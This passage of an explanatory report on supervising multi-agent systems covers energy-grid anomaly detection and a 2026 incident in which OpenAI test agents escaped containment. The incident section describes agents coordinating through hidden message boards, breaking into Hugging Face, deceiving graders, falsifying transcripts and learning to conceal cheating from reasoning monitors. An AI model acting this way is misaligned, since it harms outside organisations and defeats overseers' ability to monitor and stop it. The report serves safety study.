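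When the attackers alternated between a minute of honest work and a minute of cheating, both reputation-based versions fell to between 80 and 85 per cent during each attack, against 95 per cent for BURP. Random pairs do better because a good reputation gains an attacker nothing. If 20 of 100 workers collude, both members of a pair are dishonest 3.8 per cent of the time and both are honest 63.8 per cent of the time, so about 6 per cent of accepted frames are wrong, however well the attackers behaved beforehand. The drawback for honest users is that every frame always needs at least twice the work.

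Kantert suggests recomputing frames from workers that later turn out to be dishonest, or using the consistency norm from the grid experiment. He did not test either remedy against these attacks. A more direct remedy would be to check a fixed share of frames from every worker, including the most trusted.

### Who enforces the norms

The agents elect one of themselves to run the Norm Manager. If it fails, the grid keeps working under the existing norms, and they can elect another. But an agent that hides its intentions well enough to win the election could change the norms in its own favour, and none of the experiments put a dishonest agent in that position. Kantert also accepts that the method needs an honest majority, because otherwise the attackers could set up their own reputation system and Norm Manager.

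The method also depends on agents' willingness to sanction others. Agents in the grid lose almost nothing by giving a bad rating. In a 2025 experiment by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, language models played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund and spend their own resources to reward or punish other players. Some models kept cooperation high, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 did much worse. Newer models may behave differently, but the result suggests that a more capable participant won't necessarily help enforce the rules when it has to give up resources to do so.

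## A neighbourhood energy system: what the observer can see and where it sits

In a neighbourhood that produces some of its own electricity, software agents can plan together how much power each wind or solar unit should supply and when each battery should charge. Emilie Frost and Astrid Nieße at the University of Oldenburg apply the observer/controller pattern to such a system. Because privacy rules may prevent an observer from collecting all the data in one place, they studied how much an observer needs to know and whether it works better at the centre or next to each device.

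The supervised system is the group of agents, each of which manages a wind plant, a solar unit, a battery or a household. Together they try to meet local demand from local production, and they change the plan when the grid operator asks, for example to relieve an overloaded line. In the main experiments, an attacker controls one wind agent and makes it send false power values.

Nothing in these experiments learns during operation. The agents search for a plan with a fixed algorithm, and the controller follows fixed rules. Only the observer contains a learned model, which is trained on recorded messages before it goes into service.

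### How one false value spreads

Frost's doctoral dissertation, *Communication Robustness in Cyber-Physical Energy Systems based on Controlled Self-Organization* (2026), explains how the agents plan. Each agent stores the target, its current information about the schedules the others have chosen, and the best joint plan known to it. When a message arrives, the agent updates this memory, looks for a schedule of its own that would improve the plan, and informs its neighbours if anything has changed. It shares its chosen schedule but not the technical limits of its device. This protects the owner's data, but the other agents cannot check whether the device can follow that schedule.

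Suppose the households need 40 kilowatts, and the wind plant can supply 15, the solar panels 20 and the battery 5. If the wind agent claims it can supply 60, the other agents can balance the plan by charging the battery at 40, since 60 + 20 − 40 = 40. But the wind plant still supplies only 15, so the neighbourhood has to import 45 kilowatts from the grid.

Frost compared false data with three other problems: an agent that stops working, a broken link to the control centre and delayed messages. She measured how far each one pushed the system outside its normal range, on a scale based on undisturbed operation. The largest deviation was 1.06 for false data and at most 0.07 for the others. The average deviation for false data was 0.01, so most false values did little damage and a few did a lot.

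The other problems are also easier to detect. If an agent stops sending its regular status messages, a simple rule can trigger an alarm. Frost found that recent attacks on energy companies often had this kind of effect, shutting devices down or making them unreachable. In 2022, for example, an attack on Deutsche Windtechnik affected the remote control of more than 2,000 wind turbines in Germany. False power values are harder to recognise because the true ones vary so much with the weather and the other agents' choices.

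### Four observers with different amounts of information

*The Role of Architectures and Information Availability for Anomaly Detection* (Frost and Nieße, 2025) compared four kinds of observer. The central observer received data from the whole network, and the per-component observer received data only from the compromised wind agent. One grouped observer covered all wind units, and another covered a random mix of wind, solar, battery and household units.

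Each observer was tested with four amounts of information. The first included only the sender and time of each message. The second added message delays and network traffic, the third added the content of the messages, and the fourth added the technical limits of the device.

Each observer used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Frost and Nieße trained it on normal messages, so it should reconstruct those well and unusual ones badly. For example, if a normal message has the values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 and the network returns 0.42, 0.48 and 0.31, the mean squared error is 0.0003. If an attacker changes the last value to 0.9 and the network returns 0.4 for it, the error rises to about 0.08. The observer raised an alarm when the error exceeded a threshold.

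The data came from a simulation of a day in July 2023, with 540,000 messages from normal operation and 60,000 from a run in which about 1 per cent were manipulated. The table gives the F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R) and equals 1 for a perfect observer. Precision P is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall R is the share of manipulated messages that the observer finds.

| Observer | Sender and time | Plus delays and traffic | Plus message content | Plus device limits |
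|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Per component | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| All wind units | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Random group | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

(The 0.12 looks like an error, since the published precision of 0.10 and recall of 0.73 give about 0.18.)

No observer worked reliably without message content. With delays and traffic data, the central observer had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.10. If 600 of 60,000 messages were manipulated, it would find about 400 of them and raise about 3,600 false alarms. Frost and Nieße had thought that false values might show up in the traffic, because other agents' responses to them change the timing of messages, but the effect was too weak for the observers to use.

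With message content, the per-component observer did best. Frost and Nieße think this is because it only has to learn how one agent behaves. The grouped observers raised few false alarms but missed about half of the manipulated messages.

Adding the device limits raised the central observer's score by only 0.02, so owners can keep those limits private with little loss. The per-component observer, which can use the limits locally, gained 0.05. Message content makes a much larger difference, but it is sensitive because a household's planned consumption can reveal when people are at home.

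### False alarms about honest agents

The per-component test covered only the agent under attack. A real neighbourhood would need an observer for every agent, and some of the alarms would be about honest agents.

If 1 per cent of messages are manipulated, a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.89 mean that about 0.09 per cent of honest messages raise an alarm. If 20 agents each send 3,000 messages a day and the false alarm rate is the same for all of them, every honest agent would cause two or three false alarms a day. A controller that excluded an agent after one alarm would soon exclude most of the agents in the neighbourhood. If all 600 manipulated messages came from one agent, that agent would cause more than 500 alarms, so a limit of 50 a day would easily separate it from the honest agents. But an attacker who sent only 40 false values a day would stay below the limit.

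The detector had also learned what is normal from a single summer day. In December, when there is less sun and households use more light and heating, it might treat genuine values as suspicious. Retraining it during operation would help, but an attacker could then shift the baseline gradually, just as a slowly failing motor can shift the baseline in a walking robot.

### Small manipulations, batteries and needless requests

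A wind agent that sends very wrong values is one of the easier cases. In her dissertation, Frost tested manipulated wind, household and battery agents with three sizes of manipulation. Small manipulations were up to 20 times the true value, medium ones 40 to 60 times and large ones 80 to 100 times. She kept manipulated messages below 1 per cent of the data for every kind of observer, because they would otherwise have been more common in the per-component data and made the comparison unfair.

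The per-component observer again did best overall. When it could see message content, it detected large manipulations by wind and household agents with F1 scores above 0.8. Medium manipulations were harder to detect in household data. Frost's summary describes these results as satisfactory, although some scores were only slightly above 0.42. No observer scored above 0.48 for small manipulations.

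Many manipulations would be too small to do much harm. Frost notes that a wind plant with a capacity of 100 kilowatts sometimes plans to supply only 0.001 kilowatt-hours. Twenty times that is 0.02 kilowatt-hours, which the plant produces in less than a second at full power. On a windy day, however, doubling the true value could leave the neighbourhood tens of kilowatts short. A test that grouped manipulations by the energy they misstate would show more clearly which ones an observer can miss without much harm.

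Battery agents were the hardest to monitor. Even for large manipulations, precision stayed below 0.3, so more than 70% of alarms were false. A battery can take in or supply power, and the simulation chose its possible schedules largely at random, so the detector had no clear pattern to learn. In earlier experiments with more realistic targets, precision and recall for battery agents were above 0.8, so the poor result may come partly from the simulation.

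The central and grouped observers detected the wind agent's medium-sized manipulations more reliably than its large ones. Frost suggests that very large false values make the honest agents choose unusual schedules too. An observer that covers all the agents must then sort through many unusual messages, most of them from agents that are only responding to the attack.

For some attacks, a central observer is better than one at the agent. Frost, Heiken and colleagues studied a battery agent that kept asking its neighbours for power it did not need in *Detecting and Analyzing Agent Communication Anomalies* (2024). An observer at the agent detected the attack more easily when the requests came every minute, but the central observer did better when they came every 15 minutes.

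Frost and Nieße therefore propose a multi-level observer. Local observers would check message content and device limits, while a central observer would look for unusual traffic across the network without reading the messages. Owners would not have to share their data, but the central observer would find few false power values.

### Removing the compromised agent

Once an observer has identified the compromised agent, the controller has to keep it out of the plan. *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (Frost and Nieße, 2026) compares two ways to do this in simulation. In the centralised version, a central controller designs a new communication network without the agent and sends it to all the other agents. In the distributed version, a local controller stops exchanging messages with the agent and warns its neighbours, which do the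 same.

The system ran normally until step 20, when the wind agent began sending false values. The controller became active at step 36, while the attack continued. Frost and Nieße measured the quality of the plan, the time the agents needed to reach it and the number of messages they exchanged. For each measure, the normal range ran from the lowest to the highest value recorded in undisturbed operation.

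| Measure | Attack, no controller | Central controller active | Distributed controller active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the plan | outside the range | within the range | within the range |
| Planning time | within the range | within the range | within the range |
| Number of messages | within the range | within the range | some peaks above the range |

Both controllers restored the plan's quality. Planning time is not very informative in this system, because the agents stop after a fixed time even if they have not finished.

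The peaks under the distributed controller come from agents spreading warnings. In a network of 20 agents with four neighbours each, a central controller needs 19 messages to inform every honest agent. If each honest agent instead warns all its honest neighbours once, they send 72 messages. This extra traffic occurs only when the controllers identify a new suspect, so it matters mainly where bandwidth is scarce.

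The experiment covers one type of attack in one application, and Frost and Nieße give the results in charts without exact figures. They also set the controller's starting time in advance. The experiment therefore shows that removing the right agent works, but not how the system would cope if the observer detected the attack late or accused an honest agent. An attacker could also misuse the distributed controller by sending false warnings about honest neighbours. Frost suggests that agents check a warning before acting on it, but a neighbour can do this only if it has suitable evidence of its own.

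### A good score for an impossible plan

The April paper measures the quality of the agents' plans by how well they meet the neighbourhood's target. This can be misleading. In the example with the false 60 kilowatts, the plan meets the target exactly even though the wind plant cannot deliver its share.

Frost found the same problem in her dissertation. Even when the wind agent sent very large false values and no controller was active, the quality of the final plan often stayed within the normal range. The compromised agent did not falsify every message, and the other agents sometimes kept an earlier plan based on its true values. In other cases, the final plan looked good but included power that the device could not supply.

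She therefore added two conditions that a plan must meet whatever its score. Every device must be able to do what the plan requires, and the plan must include every device that is still available. The second condition matters because excluding an agent also takes its device out of the plan. If an attacker has taken over only the software, the neighbourhood needlessly loses a working wind plant.

To avoid this, a controller can give another agent the task of running the plant. A central controller can do this easily if it has a list of all devices and their agents. A local controller may not know what its neighbour manages. In Frost's tests, a local controller could take over the task only if its own agent managed the same type of device, as in a wind farm.

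Frost's dissertation measured a multi-level controller, which the April paper had only described. In Frost's version, a local controller excludes the suspect, warns its neighbours and informs a central controller, which reorganises the network and reassigns the task. When given false data, the central, distributed and multi-level controllers all produced good plans that the devices could carry out. Frost concludes that the three differ little if they can take the same actions.

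The central controller no longer had an advantage in message numbers in these wider tests. Under all three controllers, message numbers left the normal range when the controller only excluded the agent, but stayed within it when the controller also reassigned the agent's task. Frost argues that a reorganised network should communicate differently, so she uses message numbers only as a possible sign of trouble.

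### A crossing where the best form depends on the traffic

In the energy system, the central and distributed controllers removed the same agent. At the road crossing without traffic lights, they can produce very different traffic, because the central controller that Cakar and colleagues built in 2008 gives priority to a whole stream of cars, while the distributed controllers decide for each car.

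In the simplest scenario, cars from the south and west drove straight ahead. The central version let about 7 per cent more cars through in 10,000 simulation steps, with less communication but a slower response:

| Measure | Central | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that left the crossing | 3,821 | 3,570 |
| Data exchanged per step | 261 Kb | 923 Kb |
| Response time | 28.5 ms | 14.4 ms |

Cakar and colleagues then made the traffic harder to manage in three ways. In the first scenario, 10 to 40 per cent of the cars turned at the crossing. In the second, the same shares of cars stopped for a while and blocked those behind them. In the third, cars without an observer or controller arrived from the north and east and drove as selfishly as possible. The distributed version did better in all three.

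The central controller chose which stream could enter, so cars from different directions did not meet inside the crossing as long as everyone drove straight. Turning cars broke this separation, and the controller had no rule for conflicts between individual cars. The distributed controllers could settle each conflict as it arose, and when a car stopped, they kept more of the others moving than the central controller did.

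The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the controller's position from the effect of how detailed its decisions are. A central controller with enough computing power to direct every car might have done well in all four scenarios. The totals also seem too low for the stated inflow. Four cars per step from each direction would bring 80,000 cars in 10,000 steps, but fewer than 4,000 exited. Either most cars could not enter or the paper gives the wrong inflow.

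Cakar and colleagues proposed a multi-level version that would switch between the two, but did not build it. A central controller would direct the cars while traffic was simple and leave decisions to the cars when it became complicated. One possible signal for the switch is the share of pairs of cars that cooperate. If λ of n cars have an observer and a controller, this share is at most

λ(λ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

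With seven such cars among ten, it is 42/90, or about 47 per cent, so three selfish cars in ten are enough to make most encounters competitive.

Yaser Chaaban, Müller-Schloer and Hähner later combined a central controller with vehicles that still make their own decisions at a junction. According to Frost, they measured robustness by comparing the throughput lost in a disturbance with normal throughput, and accounted for the size of the disturbance. If an accident cuts traffic from 100 vehicles an hour to 80, the loss is 20 per cent. A controller that limits the loss to 20 per cent after a large accident is more robust than one that does so after a small one. Frost and Nieße point out that the study did not consider limits on what an observer may read or a controller may do.

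### Choosing where to put the supervisor

Earlier work in organic computing advised designers to choose between central and distributed supervision based on the system's size, its complexity and how much its components differ. Frost and Nieße add two criteria, the information an observer can obtain and the actions a controller can take. In their neighbourhood, these may determine the choice before anyone compares performance. If owners refuse to send message content to a central office, only local observers can detect false power values. A central controller is useful even without access to the messages if a local one cannot take over a neighbour's wind plant.

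Whether central or distributed supervision needs less communication depends on the system. At the crossing, distributed supervision needed about 3.5 times as much data, because every car had to report to several neighbours. In the energy system, local observation needs less communication, because a local observer can read the messages its agent already sends, whereas a central observer needs a copy of every message in the network. However, spreading a warning afterwards takes more communication with local observers.

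As a neighbourhood grows, central detection takes more work and local warnings have further to travel. If it grows from 20 agents to 2,000 and each still sends 3,000 messages a day, a central observer has to check six million messages a day instead of 60,000, while each local observer still checks 3,000. If the agents form a simple ring, a local warning has to travel up to 1,000 steps instead of 10 to reach every agent. Frost's agents use a ring with extra links across it, which shortens these paths considerably. A central controller can warn every agent directly, but if it fails, no agent gets the warning.

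The observer's position also determines what an attacker has to defeat. An observer that can read a device's technical limits may run on the same computer as the agent it monitors, so an attacker who takes over that computer could also switch off the observer. A neighbour's observer would still receive the false values, but it would have to judge them without the device's limits and with fewer of the agent's messages. Frost and Nieße's best detection scores assume that the observer next to the compromised agent still works properly.

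## Training runs of large AI models: monitoring, stopping and restarting

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Unlike the wind agent in the energy neighbourhood, these models had not been taken over by an outside attacker. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own models were responsible. By the start of October, it had paused and restarted its most advanced training twice.

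OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards have parts similar to those of the observer/controller pattern, though the companies do not use its terms. The supervised system is a training or test run in which many copies of a model, which the companies call agents, work on tasks with tools such as a command line. Monitoring programs are the observer, and the controller consists mostly of people on call.

A model's responses depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After release the weights usually stay fixed, so a supervisor has to handle the model's actions but not changes in the model itself. The July break-in happened during tests, but earlier training had strengthened the habits behind it. Even without any change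 in weights, the agents could pass on knowledge by leaving notes for one another.

### What the monitors covered

Before July, OpenAI had two kinds of observer. A security tool watched for unusual network traffic and account activity in the research environment. Other programs read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while it works out what to do. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says these reasoning monitors had concentrated on internal coding work, not on research runs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted eight days earlier, the company says they had also concentrated on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. By either account, they did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

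The new system described in the earlier post works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text that a model produces in one step. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the reasoning, the actions and the whole sequence of events. If the detectors flagged one token in 10,000, the investigators would examine only 100 cases per million tokens. Even so, OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

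OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after the system finds something worrying. In the most serious cases, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the run.

The controller can intervene at different scales. In OpenAI's coding tool, a second model can block a single risky action or ask the user to confirm it. Staff can stop a run, disable one test throughout the company or pause a whole class of training. They can also restore access gradually. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew a model for long tasks from internal use after failures its earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, since each step of a harmful plan can look harmless, before restoring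 limited access.

### Ten weeks of warnings

The dates in the following table come from OpenAI's technical report, in Coordinated Universal Time:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents during a training run | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a shared internal service | An OpenAI team noticed notes and forbidden internet access at about this time |
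| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | A security alert led OpenAI's staff to the test; they did not stop it |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service | OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
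| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A security alert started an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, informed Hugging Face and stopped the test |
| 25 July | – | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

The alert on 19 July came almost eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and it concerned OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face's. Staff made the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

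Detection was slow, but the response to the alarms also failed. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, the observer raised a correct alarm and staff traced it to the right test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. After the second alarm, OpenAI intervened but treated the problem as a fault in the shared service. It removed a shared credential, closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July. Within about a day the agents were back on the internet. When the leaders responsible for incident response acted, they had not yet understood the most important fact, which was that the agents were communicating.

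Some of the agents used a research model that had trained while the first message board existed. OpenAI had removed the board, but rebuilding the service did not change the model's weights, and these agents soon found a new way to leave messages.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

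OpenAI also claims that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It already knew what to look for when it made this claim, so the claim is weaker evidence about the next incident, which may look different. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, so the new 30-minute rule is at least as important as the new detectors. On 27 June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run should stop unless staff can show that the alarm is false. OpenAI is working on a way to end test runs automatically if nobody answers an alert.

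An hour can still be too long. On 11 July, credentials from Hugging Face's production systems were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first successful attempt to extract data.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at the company. The researchers analysed the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions.

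OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks and tried to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make it accept a false solution. The attack was an attempt to find clues. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information.

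The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer, so hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

Some of them succeeded in falsifying the record. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the recorded actions or results differed in places from what had happened. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, but they warn that they may have missed better disguised ones. OpenAI seems to contradict this finding in its report, where it says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts the investigators received, but neither report makes this clear.

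The agents' written reasoning showed their intent much more clearly than the record of their actions did. In it, they discussed how to fool the scorer and acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Because they showed little interest in disguising these notes, the notes were especially useful to an observer.

OpenAI chose the dates for the investigation and agreed to its questions. The investigation did not cover the company's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they did not check OpenAI's own report. The numbers of agents and messages therefore have independent support, but OpenAI is the only source for who ignored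 which alert.

### How training rewarded the wrong habits

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to faulty tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. These 198 made up 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. The company had also trained the main model to be unusually persistent, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to look for a way out.

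Training had already rewarded similar shortcuts. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. The training algorithm reinforced this like any other success, making such behaviour more likely. OpenAI later searched the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment had become more common over part of the run.

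The same search found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. An observer that only counted unauthorised messages would have missed this change in what the model was learning.

Stopping a run prevents further harm, but what the model has already learned stays in its weights. Developers can go back to a version saved before the unwanted behavior began, if they know when that was, or train the model further to remove the behavior. OpenAI stopped using the main model and the models derived from it, which could have inherited the same behavior.

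### When the monitor becomes part of the reward

Penalising a model whenever a reasoning monitor spots cheating can teach the model to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a solved task. Working honestly, it succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and by cheating 90 per cent of the time. A monitor detects 80 per cent of the cheating that the model openly plans in its notes, but only 10 per cent if the notes do not mention it. Each detection costs 1 point. The average rewards are then:

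- honest work: 0.2
- open cheating: 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1
- concealed cheating: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

The penalty makes open cheating less rewarding than honest work, but concealed cheating still earns four times as much reward as honest work, so training will favour it if the model ever tries it. The number of alarms then falls, and the observer reports an improvement although the cheating continues.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this effect in 2025 with a model that cheated at programming tasks. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to leave the intention out and often cheated anyway.

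OpenAI therefore tries to hide the reasoning from the automated graders that determine the reward. In the example, open and concealed cheating would then both earn 0.9, so concealing its plans would not increase the model's reward, though cheating still would. Developers have to use the monitor's findings to repair the tasks or the grader, without including those findings in the reward.

This separation can fail by accident. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had been able to read the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during training. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* (2026), a forum post about the disclosure, the company found no clear signs that these models had become harder to monitor. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that had learned to hide its intentions well would also show few signs.

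The monitor can influence the reward even when no grader reads its reports. If training counts stopped attempts as failures, open cheating in the example earns 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 on average and concealed cheating earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Developers can leave stopped attempts out of the training data, though Orseau and Armstrong warned that deleting interrupted runs can also bias a learner. Choosing the model version that sets off the fewest alarms creates the same pressure to conceal cheating, but more slowly.

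Reasoning can also become less informative even when nobody grades it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so a habit that training rewards in answers may spread to the reasoning. For example, if developers reward brevity to save computing power, the model may write down fewer of its steps.

In an August post, OpenAI announced that it would use reward models, programs that score behaviour during training, more widely to discourage unsafe actions. It did not specify in the post whether the reward models read the reasoning of the model being trained. Even if they judge only actions, that model could learn which unsafe actions they miss. At least one monitor should therefore have no influence on training, so that its alarms remain informative.

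### Two pauses and two restarts

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then allowed each kind of work to resume once it met new security rules. On 7 August it added stricter rules for Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the attack, because Astra might be able to break into well-protected systems without human help.

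On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the models' behaviour. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

As part of its evidence for releasing Astra, OpenAI imitated the July situation by giving models very hard or impossible tasks with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, tried to reach the targets in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never did. The difference is large, but how much it shows depends on how well the imitation matches reality, as with a signal plan tested in a traffic simulator. A result of zero also doesn't establish that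 the true rate is zero. If OpenAI had run 100 independent tests, the result would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent, or 36 agents out of 1,200.

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and paused training of its most capable models. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed. If so, better detection alone would not have been enough, because staff also need a reliable way to stop the run.

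The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that, after its September pause, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. It announced this only on 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their environments, reached the internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting.

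In the statement quoted by The Tribune, the company also says that its tests found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out a more difficult route that a persistent agent could find, and persistence was one of the causes of the July incident.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported on an independent pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

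OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that this successor to Astra had done worse in safety tests. Astra's good results evidently did not carry over to the next version, so developers have to repeat such tests after further training. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

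### Making the case for a restart

Before each restart, somebody had to judge that the run was now safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasons for such a judgment so that others can examine them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. But an AI model can cause harm before its release, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the requirement to development, including training.

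A safety case for a training run would need evidence that the agents can't leave their environment, that monitors would notice an attempt in time, that staff can stop the run, and that the reward doesn't teach the model to evade the monitors. Writing the case can expose weak evidence. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the shared service, three attempts by agents to reach outside addresses failed. These failures didn't prove that the repair had worked, and about 35 hours later another attempt succeeded.

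OpenAI moved towards this kind of argument in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, it accepted that its responsibility covers training as well as release, that it needs stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, and that it needs to be willing to slow down when protections fall short. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns until AI companies have common safety standards.

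Anthropic has since delayed a run before it began. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research runs continue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who announced the decision on 30 November, said the company would extend the delay if its security had not improved enough by January. He also said that no incident prompted the decision, although KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recalls that a review of 141,000 test runs, made public on 30 July, showed that the company's Claude models had broken into three organisations. Such a delay takes time, but the model has not yet learned any bad habits that need removing.

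On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that all developers agree on a limit to their models' capabilities and on what they must demonstrate before exceeding it, such as a replacement for the monitors that read written reasoning. He suggests measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts the next token in a fixed set of texts. On OpenAI's internal code, the prediction error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which. Exame points out that companies' figures are hard to compare because they use different data, and that training after the first stage can add capabilities without changing the prediction error. Reinforcement learning is one such kind of training, so a model could become much better at breaking into computers while its measured distance from the limit stayed the same.
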